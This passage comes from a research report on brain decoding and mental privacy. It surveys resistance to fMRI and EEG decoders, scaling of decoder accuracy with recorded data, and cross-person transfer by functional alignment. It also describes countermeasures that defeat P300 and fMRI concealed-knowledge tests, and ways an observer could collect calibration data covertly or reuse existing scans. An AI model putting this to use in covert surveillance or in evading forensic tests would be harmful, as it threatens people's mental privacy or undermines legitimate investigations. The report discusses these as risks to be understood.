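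### Thinking about something else

A person without a software lock can still try to spoil the recording. *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading for Mental Privacy* (2017) describes two ways to do this. Small muscle movements can add enough noise to make the data unusable, but an observer can usually detect this by comparing the recording with other people's. Thinking about the wrong thing, or doing a task only some of the time, is harder to detect.

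Tang and colleagues tested the second kind of resistance with their fMRI decoder. Volunteers listened to a story while they silently counted by sevens, named and pictured animals, or told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story clearly reduced the decoder's accuracy, but counting did so less reliably. This may be because the decoder relies on brain activity related to meaning. Naming animals or telling a story makes people think about other meanings, while someone who is counting may still follow part of what they hear.

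The team also played two stories at once and asked volunteers to attend to one. The decoder's output resembled that story more than the other, so what it could recover depended partly on attention, which people can control without moving.

This kind of resistance has limits outside the laboratory. The volunteers knew when the story would start and could begin their own task in time, but a prisoner asked an unexpected question may think of the answer before starting to list animals. The substitute thoughts also have to be harmless, because the same decoder can recover some of the meaning of a story a person tells themselves.

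### Lessons from lie detection and memory tests

Forensic researchers have studied resistance for longer, in tests that are much less technically demanding. They look for signs that a person is lying or recognises something, such as a murder weapon that only the culprit would know, and don't try to reconstruct thoughts.

One common test measures the P300, a rise in voltage at the scalp that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare or meaningful. The examiner shows the important item, called the probe, among several irrelevant ones, and calculates

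D = P300 to the probe − average P300 to the irrelevant items

Suppose the murder weapon produces a response of 10 microvolts and four other weapons produce 4 microvolts each. D is then 6 microvolts, which suggests that the suspect recognises the murder weapon. The suspect may be unable to suppress the response to it, but can increase the responses to the other weapons by giving each weapon a private meaning, for example by secretly wiggling a different toe for each one. If all four responses rise to 10 microvolts, D falls to zero.

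Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2004 that this trick works. In one version of the test, it cut the detection rate for people with guilty knowledge from 82% to 18%. Rosenfeld later designed a test that is harder to beat and reported that it detected most people who used such tricks, so a countermeasure may not keep working as tests improve.

fMRI is vulnerable too. Ganis and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the scanner*, tried to detect when people were concealing that they recognised a date that was important to them. The method was right for every participant until they learned to make tiny, hidden movements in response to some of the irrelevant dates. Accuracy then fell to 33%. In 2015, Uncapher and colleagues found that people could also hide whether they recognised a face by changing what they attended to and remembered. The decoder worked when they responded honestly but became unreliable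 when they tried to conceal their memories.

These countermeasures are easy to learn, but the person has to know how the test works. Unlike a sentence decoder, a recognition test could help an interrogator confirm a fact they already suspect without decoding any inner speech.

### When cooperation does not protect people

For inner speech, Goebel's claim that decoding requires cooperation describes current technology well. But an observer can get around the need for willing cooperation in several ways.

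Coercion would probably work better during calibration than during an interrogation. An interrogator could play hours of stories to a prisoner and then ask questions about the plot, as Marquardt and colleagues did to check that their volunteer was paying attention. A prisoner who answered correctly must have followed the stories. No such check exists for private thoughts, because the interrogator doesn't know the right answer. Poor results could mean that the prisoner was resisting or that the decoder worked badly for that person. An innocent prisoner could be punished for a weak signal, or for a fluent sentence that the language model had made up.

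People who don't know about a decoder won't resist it, and someone absorbed in a podcast while wearing a headset may be paying as much attention as any study volunteer. Poor signal quality and a lack of labelled data protect that person's inner speech today, rather than any ability to refuse. This protection could weaken as decoders improve, without the person noticing.

An observer can also draw out responses that people don't intend to give. The arrow experiment showed that an ordinary memory task can prompt inner speech without anyone asking for it, and a P300 test relies on a reaction that comes too quickly for a deliberate decision. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026) points out that an observer can learn about a person's state without decoding any thoughts. Listing animals wouldn't hide a person's exhaustion, even if it hid the plot of a story.

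A person can't resist the decoding of a recording that has already been made. A volunteer who listened attentively in 2023 can't go back and think about something else when a better decoder arrives. The later decoder could recover only what the person perceived or thought during that session, and only as much as the scanner captured. But the recording might also serve as calibration data for the same person. An interrogator who obtained it could skip the hours of attentive listening that calibration requires, and would need to overcome the person's resistance only during the interrogation.

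## How does accuracy grow with more recorded data?

Stored recordings become more revealing as decoders improve, and training a decoder on more data is a dependable way to improve it. In the largest studies of picture, typing and language decoding, accuracy was still rising when the researchers ran out of recordings. But each further gain usually requires doubling the data.

The gain from more data depends on the task. With EEG recordings of silent reading, accuracy grows so slowly that more data alone is unlikely to produce a useful decoder. With MEG recordings of typing, getting 19 characters in 20 right might take a few hundred hours of data or several thousand, since the published results fit both estimates.

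### Two kinds of curve

Researchers mostly describe these improvements with one of two formulas. In log-linear scaling, each doubling of the data adds the same amount to the score:

score(D) = a + b · log₂ D

Here *D* is the number of hours of recordings, *a* is the score with one hour, and *b* is the gain per doubling. If *b* is 5 percentage points, going from 10 to 20 hours adds 5 points, and so does going from 100 to 200.

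In a power law, each doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining error:

error(D) = c + A · D^(−α)

The constant *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks. If α is 0.5, each doubling of the data cuts the removable error by about 29%, because 2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71.

The floor exists because a decoder learns from training data which patterns to look for, but more training data doesn't reduce the noise in new recordings. If a recording doesn't contain the information, a better-trained decoder can't recover it.

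Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so log-linear growth must eventually end. But over a short range of recording amounts, a log-linear curve can look almost identical to one that levels off, and most brain datasets cover only a short range.

### Pictures: four kinds of scanner

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, makes the broadest comparison. It combines eight public datasets in which 84 people looked at pictures for a total of 498 hours. The researchers trained decoders to predict each picture's features from brain activity recorded during a single viewing, and scored them by the correlation between predicted and true features, where 1 is perfect.

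The score rose log-linearly with the amount of data for every type of scanner and did not level off. The table shows how many viewings a decoder needed to reach a correlation of 0.01, just above chance, and what the fitted curves predict for a budget of $131,200, roughly the cost of the largest dataset.

| Scanner | Viewings to reach 0.01 | Estimated cost per hour | Predicted correlation for $131,200 |
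|---|---|---|---|
| 7-tesla fMRI | 57 | $1,093 | 0.363 |
| 3-tesla fMRI | 123 to 522 | $935 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| MEG | 2,300 | $550 | 0.210 |
| EEG | about 5,000 | $263 | 0.123 to 0.197 |

One viewing of a picture in a 7-tesla scanner is as useful for decoding as nearly 90 with EEG. But EEG is cheaper and much faster. One of the EEG experiments showed a new picture every 100 milliseconds, while one of the fMRI experiments allowed 10 seconds per picture for the blood response, so EEG collected 100 times as many responses per hour. EEG and MEG can therefore compete with an ordinary hospital scanner for the same money.

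Only the 7-tesla prediction in the last column falls within the range that Banville and colleagues measured, so the other predictions are less certain. The budget would buy about 500 hours of EEG, but the largest EEG dataset in the study had 80 hours, so the EEG figure assumes that the straight-line trend continues well beyond the data. For each proportional increase in recording time, accuracy improved about 1.4 times as much with MEG as with EEG, and about 1.7 times as much with 7-tesla fMRI as with EEG.

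Better algorithms helped the noisiest sensors most. Replacing a simple linear decoder with a neural network roughly doubled the score for EEG but raised it by only about 20% for 7-tesla fMRI. A forecast based only on the amount of recorded data could therefore underestimate how quickly EEG decoding will improve.

### Language: from 3 hours to 175

For years, most EEG studies of language recorded each person for a few hours at most. Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law in Neural Data*, recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours. Their decoder chose the right stretch of speech from 512 candidates 48.5% of the time, and the right one was among its top 10 choices 76% of the time, according to Marquardt and colleagues. When the team used only about three hours of the data, accuracy fell almost to the level of earlier studies.

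This improvement suggested that EEG decoders had performed badly partly because researchers had trained them on too little data. It is weaker evidence about how much language EEG can pick up from the brain, because the decoder may have improved partly by learning to use signals from the muscles that move when someone reads aloud.

Silent reading avoids most of this problem, and there the curve is much flatter. Marquardt and colleagues trained their decoders on between a tenth and all of their training recordings, or roughly 4 to 39 hours, and always tested them on the same remaining text. In the simplest version, the EEG's contribution to top-10 accuracy rose from 5.0 to 10.1 percentage points. (These figures are for one choice of settings. The 7.5 points in the previous section was an average over many.)

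The points lie very close to a straight line with a slope of 4.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. If the line continued, 3,900 hours of training data would raise the contribution to about 20 points. To record that much, one person would have to read for eight hours every day for 16 months. The version that also used the preceding text improved faster. Its contribution, not counting what it gained from each word's position, rose from 3.8 to 11.3 points, and the same extrapolation gives about 26 points at 3,900 hours.

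*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest heard-speech dataset from one person, with about 80 hours of MEG. That is eight times as much as the largest comparable dataset from another group. Analyses of the first 50 hours had found no plateau in accuracy. But the timing leaks described earlier could distort this trend, because a decoder that guesses words from the gaps between them also improves with more data. Rising accuracy is evidence of better brain decoding only if a decoder trained on noise doesn't improve in the same way.

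A change of method can also shift the whole curve. *MEG-XL*, by Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), describes a decoder pretrained on about 300 hours of unlabelled MEG from 800 people. It matched the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with a fraction of the labelled data, in one example 1 hour instead of 50. Even if timing cues account for part of this result, a curve measured with one decoder may be a poor guide to how much data the next one will need.

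### More hours or more people?

Someone who wants to decode a particular person's brain activity could record that person for longer or collect data from other people. Findings differ on which works better.

Banville and colleagues found little benefit from adding people. Their largest group had 48 people with just under an hour of EEG each. Doubling the number of people used for training from 24 to 48 raised the correlation by only 0.004, which was not statistically significant. In two of the fMRI datasets, adding people made the decoder worse. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) also attributes recent progress in fMRI decoding partly to datasets with many hours from each person.

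*Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2025) found the opposite for other EEG tasks, where recruiting more participants helped more than recording each one for longer.

Brain2Qwerty version 2, Meta's typing decoder, also benefited from other people's data. *Text Without Typing* reports a median word error rate of 66.5% when the decoder was trained on one person at a time, and 47.8% when it was trained on all nine people together. The pooled version had nine times as much data, including the same ten hours from the person being decoded, so the comparison doesn't show whether another 80 hours from that person would have helped more.

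Mantegna and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. They added recordings from 32 people, about 40 minutes each, to the 80 hours from their main listener. The added data improved decoding for that listener on podcasts and on two collections of spoken sentences, but slightly reduced accuracy on the Sherlock Holmes audiobooks that made up most of the 80 hours. Other people's data seem to help most where the person's own data are scarce.

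A study from September 2026 offers a way to make sense of these results. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, trained five neural networks on four EEG datasets while varying both the number of people and the amount of data from each. They then fitted a power law with a separate term for each:

loss = A · T^(−α) + B · P^(−β) + c

The loss measures how wrong the decoder's predictions are, T is the amount of data per person, and P is the number of people. Suppose the exponents α and β are both 0.5, and the time term currently contributes 0.1 to the loss and the people term 0.4. Doubling T or P shrinks its term by 29%, so doubling the time per person lowers the loss by 0.03, while doubling the number of people lowers it by 0.12. If the two contributions were swapped, longer recordings would be the better choice. Whether hours or people matter more therefore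 depends on which is scarcer and on the task.

In the four datasets, the number of people mattered more for detecting abnormal EEGs, while the amount of data per person mattered more to most of the networks for recognising sleep stages. Neither mattered consistently more when people imagined movements. In a separate test with one network, Mauricio and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the number of people it came from. This usually made little difference. One exception was a very small dataset, where 5 people with 72 short recordings each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each.

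They nevertheless advise recruiting more people first, because a few minutes per person was enough for some of their tasks. That advice may not apply to decoding language or pictures, because all three of their tasks have only a handful of possible answers. In one of the two abnormality datasets, each person supplied 2.4 minutes of usable EEG, so that dataset couldn't show what ten hours would add.

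Two differences between the studies probably explain much of the disagreement. The first is whether the decoder was tested on new people. Mauricio and colleagues tested only on people who were absent from the training data, so their decoder had to learn patterns that brains have in common, which required data from many people. Banville and colleagues tested on the same people they trained on, so their decoder could use patterns specific to each person.

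The other is how much people's signals resemble each other. Deep sleep produces similar slow waves in almost everyone, whereas the fine patterns of activity that distinguish one photograph from another vary between brains. Typing may fall somewhere in between. People using the same keyboard make many of the same finger movements, which would explain why Brain2Qwerty gained from pooling data across people, even though it too was tested on people whose recordings it had trained on. Nobody has checked this directly. A good test would be to retrain Brain2Qwerty several times on the same total hours of recordings, varying the number of people they come from.

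How accuracy grows with more recorded data determines who would have to supply that data for decoding to threaten privacy. At stages 2 to 4, the observer is interested in one person and may be able to record that person for many hours. At stage 5, the observer has no calibration data from the targets, so they can only collect more data from other people.

### How much data would accurate typing need?

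Zhang and colleagues report that Brain2Qwerty version 2 improved log-linearly with the amount of data. Meta suggests that more data alone could narrow the remaining gap with implants. Any estimate of how much data this would take depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

In *Text Without Typing*, the encoder, which is the part that reads the brain signal, got about 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of recordings pooled across people, and about 25% wrong with 90 hours. Suppose the goal is a 5% error rate.

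Between the two points, the data grew by a factor of 4.5 and the error fell by 25 percentage points. On a log-linear curve, every further 4.5-fold increase removes another 25 points. Getting from 25% to 5% means removing 20 points, or 20/25 of such a step:

D = 90 × 4.5^(20/25) ≈ 300 hours

On a power law with no floor, every 4.5-fold increase halves the error, as it did between 20 and 90 hours. Getting from 25% to 5% means dividing the error by five, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, halvings:

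D = 90 × 4.5^2.32 ≈ 2,960 hours

The two estimates differ tenfold even though both curves pass through the same points. Between those points the curves are hard to tell apart. At 42 hours, the log-linear curve gives an error of 37.5% and the power law 35.4%. The estimates differ because the curves diverge beyond the shared points. After another 4.5-fold increase, to 405 hours, the log-linear error falls another 25 points, to zero, while the power-law error halves again, to 12.5%.

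The log-linear curve predicts an implausible zero errors at 405 hours and a negative error rate beyond that. The real curve must flatten before then, so 300 hours looks optimistic. The power law's estimate of 2,960 hours could also be too low, because the error rate might never fall below some minimum. With a minimum of 4%, the same two points give about 31,000 hours, and with a minimum of 5% the encoder would never quite reach the goal.

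The estimates are also sensitive to rounding. The Decoder gives the encoder's error on the full dataset as 28%, rather than 25%.

| Shape of the curve | Hours to reach 5%, if the error at 90 hours is 25% | Hours to reach 5%, if it is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 300 | 430 |
| Power law, no floor | 2,960 | 7,850 |
| Power law, 4% floor | 31,000 | 140,000 |

Doubling the recorded data to 180 hours could narrow this range by ruling out one of the curves. At 180 hours, the log-linear curve through the first pair of points predicts an error of 13.5%, while the power law without a floor predicts 18.2%. That difference of nearly five points should be large enough to measure.

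Money is unlikely to prevent anyone from finding out. At Banville's rough figure of $550 an hour for MEG, 300 hours would cost $165,000 and 2,960 hours about $1.6 million, which a large technology company or a government could easily afford. It is less clear where the hours would come from. One person would need 370 eight-hour days in a scanner to supply 2,960 hours. If pooling recordings from different people continues to help, 296 people could supply ten hours each. The two published points are based only on total hours, so they don't show whether pooling would be enough.

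All these figures are for typing, where the keyboard records the correct text automatically. Nobody has a reliable way to label inner speech, so an observer can't obtain 300 hours of correctly labelled data for it.

### Averaging over repeats

More training data improves the decoder, but it leaves each new recording as noisy as before. Averaging repeated recordings does reduce that noise, but at best by the square root of the number of repeats. To see why, suppose each recording *xᵢ* contains the same brain response *s* plus some noise *nᵢ*, whose typical size is σ:

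xᵢ = s + nᵢ

The average of *k* recordings still contains the whole of *s*. If the noise is independent from one recording to the next, it partly cancels out. Its variance falls from σ² to σ²/k, so its typical size falls to σ/√k, and

signal-to-noise ratio after averaging = √k × (s/σ)

Four repeats double the ratio and 100 repeats multiply it by ten. Doubling it again would take 400.

In practice, an improvement of √k is close to the best case. Some noise is similar from one repeat to the next, for example because the volunteer is tense throughout the session. If the noise in any two recordings has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 repeats improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 3.0 instead of 10, and no number of repeats could improve it by a factor of more than 3.2. The response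 itself may also weaken as the volunteer gets bored. Banville and colleagues found that additional viewings of a picture improved decoding with every type of scanner, but by less and less.

Repeated recordings of the same sound can still raise accuracy substantially. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) used MEG from one listener to identify which of 39 speech sounds the person had heard. Their best method used a neural network to score each recording separately, then averaged the scores rather than the raw signals, in both training and testing. Its accuracy was 24% with 10 recordings of a sound and 64% with 100, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

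Özdogan and colleagues also tested inner speech. One volunteer imagined saying a digit at a visual cue, and the best method identified the digit from ten attempts 53% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is much better than the results of the five-word experiments in the previous section, although the recordings may also contain the brain's response to the cue.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which recordings belonged together and when each response began. The same was true of SimpleB2T, which needed five labelled recordings of each word to perform well. A passing thought usually yields only one recording (*k* = 1).

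Some thoughts recur, such as a worry that returns 20 times a day. An observer could average recordings of the 20 occurrences to reduce noise, but would first have to find them among hours of other activity and align them precisely. A brain wave that repeats ten times a second completes a cycle in 100 milliseconds, so two copies misaligned by 50 milliseconds cancel each other. Averaging badly aligned recordings could therefore erase the signal along with the noise.

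An interrogator who controls the stimulus can show a suspect the same face 100 times, know exactly when it appeared each time, and average the responses. Repetition therefore improves tests of whether someone recognises a face far more than it improves attempts to find out what they are thinking.

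## Does a decoder trained on some people work on others?

A decoder usually needs some recordings of each new person, but the amount needed has fallen sharply. With fMRI, about an hour is now enough to transfer a language decoder to someone new, although the decoder loses 40 to 46% of its margin above chance. With no recordings of the new person, fMRI decoders recover only a rough impression of what that person is looking at, and MEG and EEG decoders for heard speech beat guessing in fewer than half of the people tested.

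### Why brains don't match

People's brains differ in size, folding and how strongly blood flow responds to neural activity. The location of each function also varies slightly, which is a harder problem. Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, explain that people share the same set of specialised regions but not their exact arrangement. If researchers line up two brains by their folds, a patch that responds to words about violence in one person may lie over a patch that responds to words about family in the other.

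These differences can be larger than the ones a decoder is supposed to detect. In *The Pictorial Cortex*, raw fMRI patterns from one person looking at different photographs resembled each other more than patterns from two people looking at the same photograph did. Without some correction, it is therefore easier to identify the person than the photograph.

Sensor position is a further problem for MEG and EEG. Each sensor records a mixture of sources, which changes with the shape of the head and how the cap or helmet sits on it. MEG systems also differ in the number and type of their sensors.

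In 2023, Tang and colleagues in Texas tested whether decoders trained on other people could decode a story that a volunteer had heard. The decoders performed poorly, which was reassuring for privacy at the time because it suggested that an observer would need many hours of recordings from every target.

### Functional alignment with two people

Functional alignment matches people's brains by how they respond instead of by anatomy. Two people see or hear the same material, and a program learns to convert one person's brain responses into the other's.

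Suppose researchers have a working decoder for Anna. Her voxel 1 responds to animals and her voxel 2 to buildings, and the decoder reports the category whose voxel is more active. They want to use it on Ben, so they show both people the same two silent clips.

| Clip | Anna, voxel 1 | Anna, voxel 2 | Ben, voxel 1 | Ben, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A house | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

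If they applied Anna's decoder directly to Ben, it would get both clips wrong. The dog makes Ben's voxel 2 more active, so the decoder would report a building, and the house would come out as an animal. But two simple rules convert Ben's responses into Anna's:

Anna's voxel 1 = 2 × Ben's voxel 2

Anna's voxel 2 = 2 × Ben's voxel 1 − Ben's voxel 2

For the dog, the rules give 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, which are Anna's values. Now Ben listens to a sentence about a horse, and his voxels have values of 1.2 and 2.1. The rules convert these to 4.2 and 0.3, and Anna's decoder reports an animal. This works even though Ben heard no words during calibration, as long as his voxels respond to the idea of an animal the same way whether he sees one or hears about one.

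A real brain has many thousands of voxels and noisy responses, so researchers estimate the rules by regression. If each row of A and B holds Anna's and Ben's activity at one moment of the shared film, they look for the converter C that minimises

‖A − BC‖² + λ‖C‖²

The first term measures how much the converted responses differ from Anna's. The second penalises large weights, which would let the converter fit the noise. To decode a new recording from Ben, they multiply it by C and pass the result to Anna's decoder.

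Nobody has to label the film, because both people only have to see the same moments of it. But it has to cover a wide range of content. If both clips had shown the same dog, many different rules would have fitted the data equally well, and most would have failed on other content, such as houses.

### An hour of silent films

Tang and Huth applied this method to the Texas decoder in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024), and published the full study in Current Biology in 2025. In the conference version, three people had each listened to 10 hours of stories in the scanner. The researchers treated each in turn as the new person and combined the predictions of decoders trained on the other two, so that the peculiarities of either brain mattered less.

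They aligned the brains using either stories or silent films, then tested the decoders on a story not used for alignment or training. The scores below show how many standard deviations from chance the decoded text was in similarity of meaning.

| Recordings from the person being decoded | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|
| 10 hours of stories, with a decoder trained on that person | 15.3 |
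| 70 minutes of stories, with other people's decoders | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films, with other people's decoders | 8.3 |

The transferred decoders kept 60% of the original margin with stories and 54% with films. These percentages compare how clearly scores differed from chance, not how much of the story a reader could follow. Tang and Huth describe the output as less precise and less consistent, though it still conveyed the meaning of the story. With the same amount of data from the new person, transfer worked better than training a decoder on that person alone.

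The team chose silent films so that the decoder could help people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Some of them can't follow a story well enough to train a decoder on it, Huth explained in Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts*. The films included Pixar shorts (Airhart, 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*). Huth told the university that "what we're decoding isn't actually language" but a representation of meaning that words and pictures share.

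The same result weakens a safeguard for privacy. Someone who agrees to watch a cartoon in a scanner has no obvious reason to think the recording could help others decode what that person hears. Tang and Huth warn that the type of data a person gives may no longer indicate what others can decode from it. A consent form that mentions only "responses to films" would be accurate but would leave out the most important use of the data.

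Films may also be easier than stories to impose on an unwilling person. A prisoner doesn't need to know the interrogator's language to follow a cartoon, and a camera can show whether their eyes are open and on the screen. But the prisoner could think about something else, and Airhart reports that the researchers say the new method still works only with willing participants.

### Damaged brains and shorter calibration

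All three volunteers were healthy and had spent many hours in the same laboratory's scanners, so they were an easy test. *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke* (Tang, Millanski and colleagues, 2025) tried a harder one by transferring decoders from three healthy people to two people with aphasia, one of whom had severe difficulty both producing and understanding language. For calibration, each of these two watched an hour of silent films and listened to three hours of stories. The decoders recovered the gist of new films and stories, which suggests that the method can tolerate large differences in anatomy. However, calibration took four hours rather than one, and the conference abstract gives no accuracy figures.

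Healthy people may need to provide less than an hour of data. In their 2026 study, Tang and Huth transferred encoding models, the part of the Texas system that predicts brain activity from text. They studied four people and trained each set of reference models on five hours of stories per person. With 24 minutes of stories from the new person, the transferred model captured most of the detail in a map of which concepts each brain region responds to. With 20 minutes of silent film, it captured many of the details. To check such maps, they compared the 20 words each voxel was predicted to respond to most strongly with the 20 from a model trained on five hours of the person's own data. The lists could overlap by more than 10%, compared with 0.19% by chance.

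Only just over 10% of the words overlapped, and the study didn't decode any text, but it does show that a new person can need less calibration without any change in the scanner. The maps also improved when the researchers used more reference people or more hours from each, with no further data from the new person. Most of the gain from extra people came from adding the second, but four volunteers are too few to show where the improvement stops.

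### Seen pictures without any calibration

Functional alignment works for pictures too. *Through their eyes* (2024) aligned several people's brain activity to one reference person's, using 952 photographs that everyone had seen, then used the reference person's decoder to reconstruct new photographs. More recent systems try to work without any calibration, which researchers call zero-shot decoding.

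*ZEBRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a decoder on seven of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested it on the eighth. The system splits the features of each scan into a part meant to be shared across people and a remainder. During training, one network learns to identify the person from the shared part, while the network that produces this part learns to make identification impossible. Training also keeps the shared features close to those of the photograph. Ideally, the shared part then describes the picture and not the person looking at it.

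*The Pictorial Cortex* describes a system trained on data from far more people. Its first network learned general patterns of brain activity from resting scans of more than 40,000 people. The researchers then trained the decoder on four datasets of scans from people viewing pictures and films, 219 people in total. To decode a new person's scan, the program generates a version of it for each person in the training data, as if the scan had come from them, then decodes every version and averages the results.

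The table compares these systems with decoders calibrated to the person. All the figures come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and chance for two-way identification is again 50%. MindTuner, like MindEye2, learns from many people and then adapts to a new one.

| Decoder | Data from the target person | Pixel correlation | Two-way identification, using CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 93.0% |
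| MindTuner | 1 hour | 0.224 | 83.5% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 79.2% |
| Pictorial Cortex | None | 0.158 | 77.5% |
| ZEBRA | None | 0.131 | 71.5% |

Calibration still makes a large difference. The zero-shot systems look close to MindEye2 with an hour of data, but Brain-IT reaches 93% with the same hour. The Pictorial Cortex figure comes from one person, on whom ZEBRA scored 72.3%, while the other figures are averages over four people.

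Two-way scores in the seventies mean that a decoder has recovered very little about the picture. At 71.5%, an average of about 280 of the 981 wrong photographs in ZEBRA's test match a reconstruction better than the right one does. A decoder that could tell only whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors would score about 75% if half were of each kind. The real systems probably make many finer distinctions unreliably, but an observer would learn about as little from them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ZEBRA's main weakness is getting the content wrong, especially with rare objects. Its scores also depend on averaging three viewings of each photograph.

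Training a decoder on more people helps, but the gains shrink as more are added. ZEBRA's two-way score for one person rose from 63.7% with four training subjects to 72.3% with seven. *The Pictorial Cortex* varied the number of training subjects from 10 to 209. Performance improved most steeply between 10 and 25 subjects and levelled off as the number approached 150. Adding more people of the same kind, scanned in the same way, is therefore unlikely to close the gap with calibrated decoders, though a better method or more varied pictures might.

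### When everyone has seen or heard the same thing

Zero-shot tests can be easier than real use because the new person and the training subjects have often seen the same material. All 177 people in one of the Pictorial Cortex collections watched the same four film clips, and the test frames came from those clips, so a test frame may come from a scene that people in the training data also watched. Two-way identification accuracy was 77.0% on this collection but 61.8% on another, in which most pictures were different for each person.

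Shared material may not explain that gap, since the collections also differ in noise and in how often people saw each picture. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, people mostly saw different photographs during training, and the results were still the best of the four. But those people shared a scanner, a procedure and a source of photographs. An observer decoding the brain activity of a stranger who is in another scanner and looking at something quite different should expect a score nearer 60% than 77%.

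### Heard speech with MEG and EEG

*Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tested transfer on 47 people who had listened to stories. Like Meta's 2023 method, the decoder picks the three-second piece of audio that best matches a brain recording. To account for sensor position, a network uses each sensor's location to convert every recording to a common layout. Shuffling the locations and retraining the decoder lowered top-10 accuracy by more than 11% on both datasets tested.

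The decoder was trained on everyone except one person, then fine-tuned on that person's recordings. For comparison, another version was trained on that person's recordings alone.

| | MEG, 3 people | EEG, 25 people | EEG, 19 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings per person | 10 hours | 2.7 hours | 1 hour |
| Pieces of audio to choose from | 1,024 | 128 | 128 |
| Top-10 accuracy by guessing | 1.3% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
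| Trained on the new person only | 25.7% | 27.7% | 18.1% |
| Trained on others, then the new person | 61.3% | 43.0% | 39.9% |
| People for whom zero-shot decoding beat chance | 1 | 12 | 8 |

Adding other people's data more than doubled accuracy in the MEG dataset and the smaller EEG dataset. In the smaller EEG dataset, the new person supplied only about 40 minutes of training data, because the researchers kept some of each hour for validation and testing. Without any data from the new person, the decoder did significantly better than guessing for 21 of the 47 people, but not for the other 26. Luck would produce two or three such successes at a 5% threshold, so some information transfers between people.

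Even these results came from favourable conditions. Within each dataset, the new person heard the same stories as the people in the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept the test passages out of training, so the decoder could not memorise them. But it could learn from several people's responses to the same second of audio, which makes it easier to separate the response to speech from each person's noise. It may also have benefited because the training and test passages shared a narrator and writing style. A decoder would have none of these advantages with someone listening to a private phone call.

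### Learning from unlabelled recordings

Pre-training is another way to use other people's data, and it doesn't require them to have heard the same thing, or any speech at all. The 300 hours of MEG used to pre-train the network in *MEG-XL* included recordings of people resting or moving. The researchers hid three-second blocks covering 40% of each 2.5-minute sample, trained the network to fill them in from the rest, and then fine-tuned it to recognise heard words.

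With 13% of the labelled training data, the model's top-10 accuracy on a list of 50 words was 47 to 57%, compared with 20% by chance. Most of the six other pre-trained models were close to chance. In the dataset with the shortest recordings per person, 13% is about 12 minutes each. The people in the test also supplied recordings for fine-tuning, so this was not zero-shot decoding.

The scores are hard to interpret because the decoder receives the overlapping windows that leak word timing. Pre-training may have helped it learn to use that timing quickly. In the dataset with the shortest recordings, accuracy was no better with all the training data (46.4%) than with 13% of it (47.0%), as might happen if the decoder had learned something easy early on. Limited data or noise could also explain this, and a noise control would help to distinguish between these explanations.

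The network could also fill in hidden brain activity better than chance in datasets it wasn't trained on, and it did better when trained on longer samples. So people's MEG signals share patterns that a network can learn in advance. But predicting how a brain signal continues falls far short of working out what the person heard.

### Could someone collect the calibration data secretly?

The table gives the smallest amounts of calibration that have produced useful results so far. The results come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

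| Content | Data from the new person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gist of a heard story, fMRI | 70 minutes of stories or silent films | 54 to 60% of the margin above chance of a 10-hour decoder |
| Seen photographs, fMRI | 1 hour | Recognisable pictures |
| Heard speech picked from a list, EEG | About 40 minutes | Right answer in the top ten 40% of the time |
| Typed sentences, MEG | 10 hours | 39% word error rate |

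Typing needs the most data from each person, even though pooling data from nine people helped. Meta tested its decoder only on people who were in the training data. Inner speech has no entry because of the labelling problem. The original Texas decoder recovered some imagined stories, and a transferred version might too, but Tang and Huth tested the transferred version on a story that participants heard.

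Nobody can be scanned with fMRI or MEG without noticing, but hiding the purpose of the scan would be much easier. A researcher or clinic could present an hour of films as a study of attention or as a way to pass the time. An ordinary hospital MRI scan would not be enough, because it shows the brain's structure, not its changing activity.

EEG data could even be collected without the wearer noticing. If someone wore an EEG headset while listening to a podcast, a company that supplied both would know which sound was playing at each moment, which is the only labelling this kind of decoder needs. However, the EEG decoders described above used laboratory caps with 64 or 128 sensors and could identify only audio that was already on a list.

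Some of the data already exist. The 177 people who watched the same film clips each did so for about an hour, roughly as long as the Texas volunteers needed. An observer could scan a few willing people watching those clips, train decoders on them, and align the 177 to them. This would work only if films with sound and a different scanner are good enough for alignment, and the observer would need another recording of any person whose thoughts they wanted to decode. But the original volunteers would not have to return, cooperate or even know, and each new reference person could make their old scans more useful.

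## Can accurate sensors leave the laboratory?

The scanners that are best at decoding language fill a room, and the headsets that people can wear all day pick up much less brain activity. The most likely way to close this gap is a newer kind of MEG sensor that works at room temperature and fits into a helmet. People wearing the helmet don't need the large scanner, but they still have to be in a shielded room. Ultrasound can now detect changes in blood flow through an intact adult skull, but researchers have not yet decoded language with it.

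### What limits each method

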